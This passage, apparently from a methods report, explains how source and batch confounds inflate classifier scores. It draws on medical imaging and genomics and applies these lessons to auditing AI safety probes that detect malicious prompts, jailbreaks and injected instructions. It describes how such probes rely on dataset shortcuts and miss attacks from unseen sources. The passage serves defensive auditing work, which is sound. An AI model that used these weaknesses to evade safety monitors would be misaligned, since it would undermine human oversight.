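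Rautenstrauch and Ohler (2025), in *Shortcomings of silhouette in single-cell integration benchmarking*, show why this fails. Because $b_i$ involves only the nearest other source, a source can get a perfect score by overlapping with just one other. They call this the nearest-cluster issue. For example, suppose there are four annotator pools, two from each of two vendors, and examples are on average 1 unit apart within a vendor and 10 units apart between vendors. Then $a_i$ and $b_i$ are both 1, the silhouette is 0, and the mixing score is a perfect 1, even though the two vendors' examples are far apart.

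The batch silhouette can also fail on real data. The study compared uncorrected data with progressively better corrections, using 24,704 bone-marrow cells from four donors at two sites, where the sites differed more than the donors within them. The silhouette favoured versions with stronger batch effects. It also ranked versions of a breast-cell atlas in reverse order, but ranked those of a lung atlas correctly. The study found 66 papers in Nature Portfolio journals that had used silhouettes to judge batch removal.

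Their repair, BRAS, defines $b_i$ as the average distance to examples from all other sources. In the vendor example that is (1 + 10 + 10)/3 = 7, so the silhouette is 0.86 and the mixing score falls to 0.14. BRAS and CiLISI both ranked all their single-cell datasets correctly. But the repair doesn't help when the differences between sources are small and spread over many features. In the earlier example with 1,000 features, examples from different sources are only about 1% further apart than examples from the same source. The mixing score would be about 0.99 with or without the repair, even though a good classifier identified the source almost every time.

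Silhouette scores are also used in medical imaging. *Benchmarking histopathology foundation models in a multi-center dataset for skin cancer subtyping* (2025) uses one to measure how strongly images cluster by medical centre, and treats the lowest score as best. Such a score needs to be paired with a second measure, especially because different mixing measures often rank the same methods differently, as *A Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Batch Integration Metrics and sBEE* shows.

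### Hospital signatures in pathology models

The best evidence of how strongly source information persists comes from pathology foundation models, which are large networks trained, mostly without labels, on microscope images of tissue. They convert each image into an embedding for other software to use. Hospitals cut, stain and scan tissue differently, and the embeddings preserve these differences.

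De Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, tested ten such models on 2,000 image patches covering five cancer types and five medical centres. A logistic regression on the embeddings predicted the centre correctly for 93% to 99% of patches, but the cancer type for only 69% to 83%. Cancer type alone cannot explain the accuracy for centres, even though not every centre supplied every cancer. The dataset had 20 equally large combinations of centre and cancer, and guessing one centre for each cancer type would be right for at most five of them, or 25% of patches.

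They also examined patches that a nearest-neighbour classifier had assigned to the wrong cancer. If the centre had no effect, a fifth of the neighbours responsible for an error should have come from the same centre as the misclassified patch. For one model, Phikon-v2, more than 95% of the closest such neighbours did.

PathoROB, a public benchmark, extended this work to 20 models, 28 biological classes and 34 centres. BIFOLD, a Berlin research institute involved in the project, reported in 2026 that the hospital could be identified from the models' embeddings with 88% to 98% accuracy. PathoROB's main score, the robustness index, counts neighbours that share an image's biological class but come from another centre, and neighbours that share its centre but belong to another class. The index is the first group's share of the total, so 1 means that biology dominates completely. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench*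 (2025) reports that the models scored between 0.463 and 0.877, and that some accuracy was still lost across centres after the images' colours were adjusted to a common standard and the embeddings were batch-corrected.

Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026), in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, found a flaw in the index. Most of an image's near neighbours share both its class and its centre, and the index ignores those. On Camelyon, a dataset of tumour and normal tissue, only 10% to 46% of images had any neighbour that counted, depending on the model, so the index compared models on different images. Their replacement, CRoMa, searches outwards from each image until it finds five neighbours of each kind. With $d_{SO}$ as the average distance to those of the same class from other centres, and $d_{OS}$ as the average distance to those of other classes from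 the same centre,

$$\text{CRoMa} = \frac{d_{OS}-d_{SO}}{d_{OS}+d_{SO}}.$$

A negative margin means that the image's centre outweighs its biology. An auditor could calculate the same margin for a harmful prompt by comparing its distance to harmful prompts from other datasets with its distance to harmless prompts from its own dataset. This requires datasets that contain both harmful and harmless prompts.

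Across 20 pathology models, the median margin on Camelyon ranged from −0.44 to 0.20, and seven models had negative medians. Even for Virchow2, one of the two best, 12.9% of images had a margin of zero or below. A nearest-neighbour classifier identified the centre with a balanced accuracy of 91% to 100%. Small differences near the top of that range came with large differences in robustness. UNI2-h had a centre accuracy of 98.6% and a robustness index of 0.515, while its relative UNI had 99.9% and 0.108. Comparing their error rates, 1.4% and 0.1%, makes more sense than comparing accuracies that round to 99% and 100%.

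Developers have since improved the index with further training. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) raised the average across ten models from 0.72 to 0.87, and *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) brought its models close to 0.9. However, the centre can still be readable when the index is high. GenBio-PathFM had the highest index in Grisi and colleagues' Camelyon results, 0.842, yet the classifier identified the centre from its embeddings with 92.7% accuracy. A plot can also make the centre look less readable than it is. BIFOLD's plot of Virchow2's embeddings separates tumour from normal tissue first and centres only second, but Grisi and colleagues could read the centre from the embeddings with 95.7% accuracy.

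Single-cell models have the same problem. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Utilities of Foundation Models in Single‐Cell Data Analysis*, found that without further training, these models removed batch effects less well than older methods built for the purpose. They could still see batch effects in plots of the output of scGPT, a leading model, for eight datasets. A plausible reason, offered by Grisi and colleagues, is that training without labels rewards a network for capturing any recurring structure, including structure that comes from the equipment. Language models also learn by predicting recurring structure, so it would be surprising if their activations carried no source information.

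### Naming the model that wrote a text

In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave the same prompts to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3, and collected 11,000 responses from each. A classifier trained on most of these responses correctly identified the model behind 97.1% of the rest, compared with 20% for random guessing. Differences in the questions can't explain the result, because every model answered the same prompts. Newer models have replaced all five, but the test is easy to repeat.

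To find out which cues mattered, they altered the responses and trained a new classifier on each altered version.

| What the classifier received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original responses | 97.1% |
| Translation into Chinese | 91.8% |
| Paraphrase by another model | 91.4% |
| Words in random order, no punctuation | 88.9% |
| Formatting only, with the words masked | 73.1% |
| One-paragraph summary | 58.1% |
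| Letters in random order | 39.1% |

Removing the formatting from a dataset of model-written text will not hide which model wrote it, and neither will having another model paraphrase it, because a paraphrase can keep the original's level of detail and order of points. An evaluation of answer quality may legitimately measure some of what survives, such as how thorough the answers are.

The name of the generating model is also an imperfect record of source, because fine-tuning can make two models write alike or make copies of one model write differently. When Sun and colleagues fine-tuned two different base models on the same ChatGPT dialogues, a classifier's accuracy at telling their outputs apart fell from 96.5% to 59.8%. When they fine-tuned two copies of one base model, each on responses from a different model, a classifier could tell the copies' outputs apart 98.9% of the time. Some recorded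 variables hardly matter; classifiers could barely tell which sampling method a model had used to choose its words, scoring at most 59.6% between pairs of methods.

In 2011, computer-vision researchers proposed "Name That Dataset", a test that involves identifying which dataset an image came from. Mansour and Heckel later applied the approach to the text used to train language models. Wang and colleagues' word-counting classifier came close to such a test for safety data, but each of their datasets had only one label, so the classifier's score combines differences in source with differences in harm.

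### False alarms when nobody recorded the batches

All these tests need source labels, but Talbot and Ke look for unrecorded batches, in data from genetic tests that count gene copies. For each sample they calculate the model evidence, which is the probability of the sample's readings under a statistical model of the test, averaged over the model's possible parameter values. The model allows for extra or missing copies of a gene, so a sample from a patient with such a change should still score well, while a sample spoiled by a bad reagent should score badly. They then check whether the scores form one cluster or two.

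Two clusters always fit at least as well as one, and the usual formula for judging the improvement is not valid here. Talbot and Ke therefore use a parametric bootstrap. They simulate new scores from the one-cluster model, fit one and two clusters to each simulated set, and see how often the improvement is as large as in the real data. They checked this method on 1,000 simulated batches of 20 samples with no batch effect. With Gaussian clusters and a 5% significance threshold, the upper confidence limit on the false-alarm rate was 7%. When they lowered the worst score in each batch by two standard deviations, the limit rose to 73%, because a single bad sample can look like a second cluster.

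Other cluster shapes were less affected by the outlier but had other drawbacks. A hypersecant shape, which has heavier tails, kept the limit at 6% with or without the outlier, but missed a known difference between two laboratories in 100 thalassemia samples (p = 0.16). The Gaussian version detected that difference (p = 0.001), but it also gave p-values of 0.023 and 0.032 for the two laboratories taken separately, where Talbot and Ke expected no batch effect. They describe the method as conservative, but that seems too favorable a description of the Gaussian version. Four known outliers that they deliberately left in the data may explain the low p-values.

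The method would be hard to transfer to prompts. An auditor could score each prompt by its probability under a language model, but an unusual topic or dialect lowers that probability just as an odd template does. The advice on false alarms is easier to use. An auditor who finds two clusters should remove the few most extreme examples and test again, and should also run the test within a single source believed to be uniform. The test can also miss real batch effects when samples are small. In Talbot and Ke's genetic data, it usually missed them with fewer than 15 samples and detected them more than 80% of the time with 25 to 30.

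### What a positive or negative result means

A source classifier that does no better than chance doesn't prove that there is no cue. The classifier may be too weak to find it. When Sun and colleagues classified the same responses from four base models (models without chat training), they got 66.0% accuracy with an older text model called BERT and 87.3% with a newer one, LLM2vec. The cue may also be rare. If 2% of the prompts in one of two equally large files contain a telltale string, and nothing else differs, the best possible accuracy is 51%. With 1,000 test prompts, that is indistinguishable from guessing, yet a safety classifier could rely on the string whenever it appears. The source label may also be wrong or too broad. An auditor can guard against some of this by planting a known cue, such as a doubled space in one file's prompts, and checking that the classifier finds it.

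A successful source classifier shows only that the information is available. The model under audit may not use it, particularly if source did not predict the label in its training data. For example, Grisi and colleagues found that the centre was almost perfectly readable from all four of the whole-slide models they tested. They then trained simple classifiers on data in which centre and diagnosis were increasingly correlated, and measured what share of their above-chance accuracy the classifiers lost. On images from centres used in training, the average loss across the range of correlations was 6.5% for MOOZY and 24.5% for Prov-GigaPath.

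Readability was still informative when it varied more. Among the 20 models that represent small patches of tissue, those with a more readable centre nearly always had lower CRoMa margins (a rank correlation of −0.94), and models with lower margins tended to lose more accuracy to the shortcut. However, the classifiers were trained on data that rewarded using the centre. Whether a safety classifier uses source information depends on its training, so the auditor has to test it directly.

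## Testing whether the model relies on the source

An auditor can run the easiest test without the classifier. The auditor scores each example by the proportion of harmful examples in its source, ignoring its content, and measures how well these scores separate harmful examples from harmless ones. If they do nearly as well as the classifier, the classifier's good performance is weak evidence that it recognises harm.

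### A baseline from the source label

The usual measure of a ranking is the AUC, or area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a random harmful example scores higher than a random harmless one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. For two sources, let $a$ be the share of all harmful examples that come from the source with the higher proportion of harm, and $b$ the share of all harmless examples that come from it. Then

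$$\text{AUC}_{\text{source}} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{a-b}{2}.$$

A balanced design gives 0.5 and a fully separated one gives 1.

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, calculated such a baseline for chest X-rays. In their data, 34.2% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York had a pneumonia label, compared with 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center. Mount Sinai supplied about 91% of the pneumonia cases but only 20% of the other X-rays. The formula gives 0.86 for these shares, and ranking the test X-rays by hospital gave 0.861. A neural network trained on both hospitals reached 0.931, which is 0.43 above the chance level of 0.5 but only 0.07 above the hospital baseline.

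Zech and colleagues also scored the network on each hospital separately, and its AUC fell to 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH. Recognising the hospital can't help when every X-ray comes from the same one, so these figures are better estimates of how well the network recognised pneumonia. An auditor can score any classifier source by source in this way, as long as some sources contain both labels.

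The baseline can be very high in alignment data. Fomin's benchmark of malicious and harmless prompts combines many public datasets, most of which have only one label. The published counts for each dataset imply a source-only AUC of about 0.97. Fomin's classifiers scored at least 0.996 in an ordinary test. A classifier could score almost that high by recognising datasets alone, but one that identified harm perfectly would also score close to 1, so the result is little evidence of which the classifiers did.

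### Leaving out one source at a time

In a leave-one-source-out test, the auditor sets aside every example from one source, trains the classifier from scratch on the rest, and tests it on the examples set aside. The auditor repeats this for each source and compares the results with an ordinary test, where training and test examples come from the same sources. A classifier that relies on cues to an example's source should do worse on a new source, because the cues it learned may be absent there or no longer predict the label.

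To keep information about the held-out source out of training, the auditor should first remove duplicates, because datasets often contain examples copied from one another. Fomin found that 10.5% of the benchmark consisted of exact duplicates across datasets, all of them harmless prompts. The auditor should also choose settings such as the layer and the threshold using only the remaining sources. Fomin chose layers partly by their accuracy on the held-out datasets, which probably inflates those results slightly.

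The auditor also has to decide what counts as one source. Leaving out one dataset is a weak test if another training dataset came from the same template or vendor. Leaving out a whole category, such as every collection of direct harmful requests, is stricter, but it also tests whether the classifier can handle a kind of content it wasn't trained on. If there are dozens of small sources, or if training takes a lot of compute, the auditor can group them into a few folds and leave out one fold at a time.

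### Precedents in medical imaging

Zech and colleagues used a third hospital system, at Indiana University, as the held-out source. The network that had scored 0.931 on the two training hospitals combined scored 0.815 there. It had scored no higher than that within either training hospital alone, so the drop probably came from no longer being able to use differences between the hospitals, and not from harder X-rays. However, Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases, so the 95% confidence interval for its score ran from 0.745 to 0.885.

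They then ran an experiment to see whether the difference in pneumonia rates was responsible. They drew five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each training hospital, kept the overall rate at 5%, and varied how the cases were divided between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Rate at the NIH | AUC at these two hospitals | AUC at Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
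| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more the rates differed, the better the network did on new patients from the same hospitals, but it never improved at Indiana. Its scores there even seem to fall, though with so few cases this is less certain than the rise at the other hospitals.

A separate network could identify the hospital for more than 99.9% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai and the NIH. It used the metal tokens that technicians place on patients to mark left and right, but removing them would not have hidden the source, because other parts of the images also revealed it. In a sample of NIH images, nearly three quarters of the regions in an average image were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. A single hospital could also contain several sources. Mount Sinai's inpatient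 wards and emergency department used portable scanners from different manufacturers and had different rates of pneumonia, and a network told their X-rays apart without error.

Several groups had trained COVID-19 classifiers on X-rays in which source and diagnosis were completely confounded, with every positive case from one dataset and every negative case from another. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt this design and tested the classifiers on X-rays from other hospital systems. The Allen School (2021), their department at the University of Washington, reports that performance stayed high on held-back images from the original datasets but fell by half on the new ones. The researchers audited hundreds of models (Physics World, *Machine learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*), so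 the failure wasn't an accident of one training run. Maps of the most influential pixels highlighted text markers and the corners of images. Training on a dataset from a single region, which should have been less confounded, led to a similar drop on outside data.

*The impact of site-specific digital histology signatures on deep learning model accuracy* (Howard, Dolezal and colleagues, 2021) examined which of 58 patient and tumour characteristics a network could really predict from a tumour slide. The slides came from The Cancer Genome Atlas, a public collection to which many hospitals contributed. In ordinary cross-validation, the researcher splits the slides into folds, trains on all but one fold, tests on the one left out, and repeats this for each fold. Slides from one hospital end up in both training and test data. Howard and colleagues instead kept each hospital's slides together in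 one fold.

If each hospital stays whole, a rare characteristic can end up almost entirely in one fold. They therefore used quadratic programming to choose the most even division. Let $n_{hc}$ be the number of patients with label $c$ at hospital $h$, let $z_{hk}$ be 1 if the hospital goes in fold $k$ and 0 otherwise, and let $N_c$ be the total with that label. For $K$ folds, the problem amounts to minimising

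$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_c\Big(\sum_h n_{hc}z_{hk}-\frac{N_c}{K}\Big)^2, \qquad \sum_k z_{hk}=1 \text{ for every } h.$$

The division matched ordinary folds perfectly for 32 of the 58 characteristics. It was badly uneven for seven, all in colorectal cancer, where fewer hospitals had contributed data.

Keeping each hospital's slides together lowered the AUC by 0.069 on average. Of 56 characteristics that had seemed predictable, 20 no longer were. The AUC for ancestry in breast cancer patients fell from 0.798 to 0.507, while scores for tumour grade and for the main types of breast cancer barely changed. If the held-out hospitals' slides had just been harder to read, the score for grade should have fallen too. An auditor can include a few properties that the classifier can almost certainly detect and check that their scores also stay about the same.

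Standardising the colours of the slides solved only part of the problem. Before this step, a network could identify the contributing hospital with an AUC between 0.964 and 0.998, depending on the cancer. Afterwards, the average AUC was still above 0.85 for every cancer and every method, and measures of texture still differed between hospitals. Standardisation reduced the share of characteristics that became undetectable when hospitals were kept separate, from 36% to between 18% and 27%. Howard and colleagues still recommend it, but not as a substitute for keeping hospitals separate. They also warn that this stricter test can hide a real association if it occurs at only one hospital.

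### Held-out datasets of malicious prompts

Fomin ran the most thorough test of this kind on safety data. The 18 datasets held 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The prompts included direct harmful requests, jailbreaks and instructions hidden in material that an AI agent reads. The classifiers were linear probes on the activations of four models: Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 27B, and the 2B and 4B versions of Qwen 3.5. For the leave-one-out test, Fomin merged two datasets that shared a system prompt, leaving 17.

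The probe on Llama's activations had an AUC of 0.996 in ordinary cross-validation and 0.912 when each dataset was held out in turn. Across models, this gap ranged from 8.0 points for Gemma to 16.5 for the smaller Qwen model. Detection rates varied widely between datasets and models. The Llama probe caught 90.8% of AdvBench but 42.8% of HarmBench, though both consist of harmful requests. It also caught 98.9% of the attacks in a dataset targeting tool-using agents, while the same kind of probe on the smaller Qwen model caught none.

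More varied training data seems to help. On the same Llama model, Wang and colleagues' probes, each trained on just two datasets, caught at most 41.7% of AdvBench and 29.0% of HarmBench. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different kinds of classifier and chose thresholds differently. Part of the improvement on AdvBench probably came from training on HarmBench, because accuracy on the pair fell from 71.1% to 44.6% when Fomin left out both together. Leaving out whole categories made much less difference for the other kinds of attack.

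To see which features depended on particular datasets, Fomin used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as a much longer list of features, most of them zero for any given prompt. Ideally, each feature corresponds to one concept. Let $w_j$ be the weight of feature $j$ in a classifier trained on everything, and $w_j^{(-i)}$ its weight when dataset $i$ is missing. The feature's coefficient retention is

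$$r_j=\min_i \frac{w_j^{(-i)}}{w_j}.$$

Suppose a feature has a weight of 2 in the full classifier and at least 1.8 in every retrained version except one, where it drops to 0.06. Its retention is 0.06/2 = 0.03, because the formula uses the worst case. Fomin flagged features with a retention below 0.5 as shortcuts. These made up 28% of the 50 most heavily weighted features for Llama and 44% for Gemma. For Llama, the figure would be 14% with a cut-off of 0.3 and 56% with a cut-off of 0.7.

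A feature that really detects attempts to extract a password can also have low retention, because it will lose weight if the only dataset containing such attempts is left out. The dataset with most of the password prompts accounted for six of Llama's 14 flagged features. The measure does find some features that a simpler check would miss. Six of the 14 fired much more often on malicious prompts than on harmless ones, so they looked like good detectors.

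Deleting the flagged features only lowered the average AUC on datasets with both labels from 0.867 to 0.866, because other features carried much of the same information. Fomin therefore doesn't claim that the flagged features cause the gap, and an auditor shouldn't either. The features are useful mainly as a list of things to inspect.

A classifier trained to identify an example's dataset reached 96.6% accuracy on the sparse features and 89.1% on Llama's raw activations. Fomin then removed the 16 raw-activation directions that best identified the dataset and retrained the safety classifier. Its performance on held-out datasets fell by 1.75 points, compared with an average of 0.02 points after removing 16 random directions. Detection improved by 21.4 points on one dataset of attacks and worsened by 34.4 on another. The removed directions contained about 9.2% of the safety classifier's weight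 vector by norm, compared with 0.4% for random directions.

Fomin concludes that information about datasets and information about safety partly overlap, but does not claim to have proved that one causes the other. Some overlap is inevitable in this benchmark because 11 of the 17 datasets have only one label, so knowing whether an example is harmful helps to identify its dataset.

Fomin tried seven standard fixes, including adversarial training, several ways of reweighting the data, and this projection. They changed the aggregate result on held-out datasets by between −1.75 and +0.7 points, so none came close to closing the gap. Fomin didn't tune them exhaustively, so better settings may exist.

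### Controls on wording

A held-out dataset differs from the training data in many ways. To isolate wording, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o paraphrase the harmless rewrites that their probes had mostly misclassified as harmful, so that the rewrites no longer resembled the original dataset. Across three models and two datasets, the probes correctly classified 21% to 37% of the rewrites as harmless before paraphrasing and 83% to 100% after.

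The content was harmless both before and after paraphrasing, so the change in the verdicts must have come from the wording. The paraphrases also introduced GPT-4o's style, so it is less clear which aspect of the wording mattered. An auditor could test the effect of that style by having GPT-4o paraphrase harmful prompts. If the probe then classifies those as harmless too, it is responding to the style of the paraphrase.

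Individual words also misled the probes. Wang and colleagues tested harmless questions containing alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process, and the probes flagged 40% to 80% of them as harmful. This is evidence of a shortcut, but not necessarily of a source effect, because violent words could also predict harm within a single dataset.

Changing the probe didn't solve the problem. Probes on the first, middle and last layers all did well on familiar datasets but caught less than half of the AdvBench prompts. A small neural network had much the same trouble with the harmless rewrites as the original classifier. But when Wang and colleagues asked three of the language models whether each prompt was safe, the models answered correctly for at least 96.5% of the prompts in each of four datasets, including AdvBench and HarmBench. The probes are therefore unlikely to have failed because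 the prompts were especially difficult.

### Permutation tests for a recorded source

If the source is recorded, the auditor can also run permutation tests, which shuffle the data as in the source-classifier test. The auditor's choice of what to shuffle and what to keep fixed determines what these tests can show.

| Test | Shuffled | Kept fixed | Meaning of a low p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted permutation | Labels within each source | Each source's proportion of harmful examples | The classifier learned more than the source |
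| Whole-source permutation | Labels of entire sources | Which examples share a source | The classifier learned more than the source |
| Partial confounder test | Source names | Outputs, labels, and the link between source and label | The output depends on the source beyond what the label explains |
| Full confounder test | Labels | Outputs, sources, and the link between source and label | The output depends on the label beyond what the source explains |

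In restricted permutation, the auditor shuffles labels among examples from the same source, retrains the classifier, and repeats this many times. A source with 90% harmful examples still has 90% after each shuffle, so a classifier can still score better by recognising the source, but nothing else about an example predicts its label. If the network could recognise the two hospitals above, its AUC after shuffling would probably be around 0.86, noticeably below the real score of 0.931. In *Indiscriminate adjustment for confounders is worse than you think*, Sinha and Raamana (2025) used restricted permutation to measure confounding bias and decide which variables needed adjustment.

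This kind of shuffling changes nothing in a source with only one label. *Detecting the impact of subject characteristics on machine learning-based diagnostic applications* (Chaibub Neto, Pratap and colleagues, 2019) addresses the same problem in smartphone tests for Parkinson's disease. Each participant contributed many recordings, all with the same diagnosis, and recordings from one person appeared in both training and test data. The researchers shuffled the diagnoses between people, giving all of a person's recordings the same new label, so a classifier could predict the new labels only by recognising people.

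On voice recordings from 22 participants, the classifier's AUCs with shuffled diagnoses centred on 0.95, and its AUC with the real diagnoses was no better. On a finger-tapping task, the AUC with the real diagnoses was higher than nearly all the shuffled ones, so that classifier had also learned something about the disease. The shuffled AUCs fell as the number of participants grew, presumably because it is harder to memorise more people.

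An auditor could also reassign the labels of whole datasets and retrain the classifier. Fomin's benchmark has six datasets that are entirely malicious and five that are entirely harmless, so there are 462 ways to choose which six receive the malicious label. If arbitrary choices also led to an AUC near 0.99, a score of 0.996 would be very weak evidence that the classifier recognizes harm. The test could miss real knowledge of harm in that case, because such knowledge could barely raise the score. The test is useless with only two datasets, because the only alternative is to swap their labels, and a retrained classifier would score equally well.

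Both of these tests require retraining. Spisak (2022), in *Statistical quantification of confounding bias in machine learning models*, developed two that need only the model's outputs, the labels and the sources. With $\hat Y$ as the output, their null hypotheses are

$$\text{partial: } \hat Y \perp S \mid Y, \qquad \text{full: } \hat Y \perp Y \mid S.$$

The partial test checks whether the output still depends on the source once the label is known. It estimates the relationship between source and label, then rearranges the source names many times in a way that preserves this relationship. With a yes-or-no label, this is roughly the same as shuffling source names separately among the harmful and the harmless examples. The p-value is the share of rearrangements in which the source explains at least as much of the variation in the outputs as it does in the original data, so a low p-value is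 evidence that the model relies on the source. The full test rearranges the labels instead. Its null hypothesis is that the source fully explains the relationship between the outputs and the label, so a low p-value is desirable in this test.

In Spisak's simulations with 1,000 examples, the partial test detected a confounder at least 94% of the time when the confounder explained about 4% of the variance in the predictions. With 100 examples, the test did nearly as well when the confounder explained about 12%. Spisak also applied the test to a model that predicted autism from the brain scans of 866 people. The predictions depended on the imaging centre (p < 0.0001) and still did after correction with ComBat (p = 0.009).

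A good safety classifier can fail the partial test if the harmful prompts in one dataset are worse than those in another. It may give the worse prompts higher scores, and a yes-or-no label won't account for the difference. Where possible, the auditor should repeat the test within levels of severity and topic. As with a source classifier, the auditor should consider the size of the effect, here the share of variance, as well as the p-value. If each label comes from only one source, shuffling the source names within a label changes nothing, so the test can't detect any problem.

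Whether the model's reliance on the source matters also depends on where the model will be used. *Predictive modelling using neuroimaging data in the presence of confounds* (Rao, Monteiro and Mourao-Miranda, 2017) defines a confound as a variable that affects the images and whose association with the target differs between the sample and the population of interest. By that definition, an auditor can't identify confounds without specifying who the users will be.

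### Why a gap is not proof

A classifier may do worse on a held-out source because the examples are harder or the labels less reliable. In Fomin's results for Llama, accuracy on a small dataset called deepset was 77.7% when deepset was held out of training and only 80.2% when other examples from it were included, so most of the errors were not caused by holding it out. The difference was much larger for jayavibhav, a bigger dataset, where accuracy was 69.1% when it was held out and 94.5% when other examples from it were included. The test examples were not the same in both conditions, but this probably doesn't matter much because the contrast between the two datasets is so large.

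Even a gap like jayavibhav's has more than one possible cause. A classifier trained on examples from a source learns the source's formatting, but also its topics and kinds of attack, which may be legitimate to learn. A source with unusually clear examples can have the opposite effect. Zech and colleagues point out that a model trained on noisy labels might do better on an outside dataset where a physician had selected obvious cases.

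A change in the proportion of harmful examples can lower accuracy even if the classifier ranks them as well as before. Let $\pi$ be this proportion in training and $\pi'$ the proportion in the new source. If nothing else changes, the correct log-odds of harm change by

$$\log\frac{\pi'}{1-\pi'}-\log\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}.$$

For example, a prompt that should get a probability of 0.5 when half the prompts are harmful should get 0.05 when only 5% are. A classifier that still returns 0.5 will raise too many alarms, though its AUC within the source is unaffected. In Fomin's study, the best threshold ranged from 0.01 to 0.73 across datasets. An auditor should therefore report both the AUC within each held-out source and the accuracy at the threshold the developer plans to use.

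An AUC can't be computed for a source with only one label. For such a source, the auditor can measure only the share of harmful examples caught, or the share of harmless ones flagged, at some threshold. Fomin's AUC of 0.912 avoids this problem by pooling the scores from all the held-out datasets, but those scores come from 17 separately trained classifiers, so a malicious prompt scored by one classifier is compared with a harmless prompt scored by another. If the two classifiers use different scales, the pooled AUC can fall even though each would have ranked both prompts correctly.

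Fomin also reports an average gap of 12.5 points on five datasets that contain both labels, so the gap isn't limited to test sets with one label. Fomin takes this as confirmation that single-label datasets don't explain the problem, but most of the training datasets still had only one label, and training on those datasets may well have produced the shortcuts that failed.

The absence of a gap doesn't prove that the model ignores the source. If every harmful dataset contains short commands and every harmless one contains polite questions, a classifier that relies on politeness will pass every test. Zech and colleagues mention a medical shortcut that testing at many hospitals would not reveal. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest tube, so a network can learn to look for the tube. It may do well at every hospital and still miss untreated patients, who most need a diagnosis.

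Leave-one-source-out testing also evaluates a training procedure rather than the classifier that the developer will release. Each round trains a new classifier without one source, while the released classifier has usually trained on all of them. The released classifier may generalize better because it has learned from more sources, or it may have picked up a cue from the source whose removal led to a good test result. To test the released classifier, the auditor can run the confounder tests on its outputs or collect examples from a source not used in its training. The new source should contain both harmful and harmless examples, ideally written by the same people under the same instructions.

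## Experiments that separate source from property

When each label comes from only one source, the auditor needs examples that the original collection lacks. In the fully separated table above, harmful prompts from file A scored 5 points higher than harmless prompts from file B. The data could not show how much of that difference came from harm, and another 20,000 prompts from the same files would not have helped. Suppose someone now writes 20 harmless prompts in file A's format. If they average 3 points higher than file B's harmless prompts, the format accounts for 3 of the 5 points and harm for the other 2. If they average the same, the format makes no difference, and if they average 5 points higher, the format accounts for the whole difference.

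The table lists five designs, roughly from strongest to weakest, with stronger designs requiring the auditor to assume less. The last design needs no new examples, but for that reason it can show the least.

| Design | What the auditor does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | Decides by lot which annotators or template each item gets | Small samples can differ by chance |
| Same item through every source | Sends identical items to all pools, templates or machines | The few items sent round may not represent the rest |
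| Crossed rewriting | Puts each kind of content into each format | The rewriter leaves traces of its own |
| Negative control | Tests data in which the property is absent or constant | The control may lack the cue that matters |
| Partial-input baseline | Hides the part of the input that carries the property | Shows that a shortcut exists, but not that a model uses it |

### Random assignment and repeated items

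If an auditor randomly splits a set of responses between two annotator pools, both pools get the same mix of responses on average, even in characteristics that nobody recorded. Overlap and ignorability then hold by design, and the difference in average ratings estimates the source effect. Similarly, if a developer randomly assigns every prompt, harmful or harmless, to one of several templates, the template doesn't help predict the label.

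Sending every response to both pools is more precise. Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the ratings, $n$ the number of ratings per pool, and $\rho$ the correlation between the two pools' ratings of the same response. The standard error of the difference between the pools is

$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}} \ \text{ with random assignment}, \qquad \sigma\sqrt{\frac{2(1-\rho)}{n}} \ \text{ with repeated items}.$$

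With $\sigma = 2$, $n = 200$ and $\rho = 0.8$, these come to 0.20 and 0.09, for the same 400 ratings. This is the cross-over design that Bridgeford and colleagues rank highest. Sun and colleagues used a version of it when they gave the same prompts to five language models, and comparing two responses from one generating model does something similar for reward models. Few projects can afford to send every item to every source, so they usually send a small set to all of them and assume that the sources treat the rest in the same way.

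### People scanned on many machines

Brain-imaging researchers call this the travelling-subject design. Yamashita, Yahata and colleagues (2019), in *Harmonization of resting-state functional MRI data across multiple imaging sites*, sent nine healthy men to 12 sites in Japan and collected 411 scanning sessions. They wanted to correct for site differences in a larger dataset of 805 people, some with psychiatric disorders, from nine of those sites. All the patients with autism in that dataset came from one site, so scanner and diagnosis were badly confounded.

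For each person they measured functional connectivity, which is how closely activity in two brain regions rises and falls together, for 35,778 pairs of regions. They then fitted two equations at once. In simplified notation, for a person with diagnosis $g$ at site $s$ in the main dataset, and for traveller $p$ at site $s$,

$$y = \mu + m_s + b_{s,g} + d_g + e, \qquad y = \mu + m_s + t_p + e.$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall average, $d_g$ the effect of the disorder, $t_p$ the traveller's own deviation, and $e$ noise. The site difference combines measurement bias, $m_s$, which comes from the scanner, and sampling bias, $b_{s,g}$, which comes from whom the site recruits. The main dataset alone can't separate them. The same travellers are scanned at every site, so differences between their scans reveal $m_s$, and the rest of the site difference in the main dataset is $b_{s,g}$.

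Measurement bias varied more across connections (a standard deviation of 0.041) than the effects of schizophrenia (0.038), depression (0.033) or autism (0.030). Sampling bias was somewhat smaller (0.021 to 0.027). Removing the whole site difference would therefore overcorrect, because it would also remove real differences between the participants. An auditor comparing two prompt datasets faces the same problem, because one may contain worse requests.

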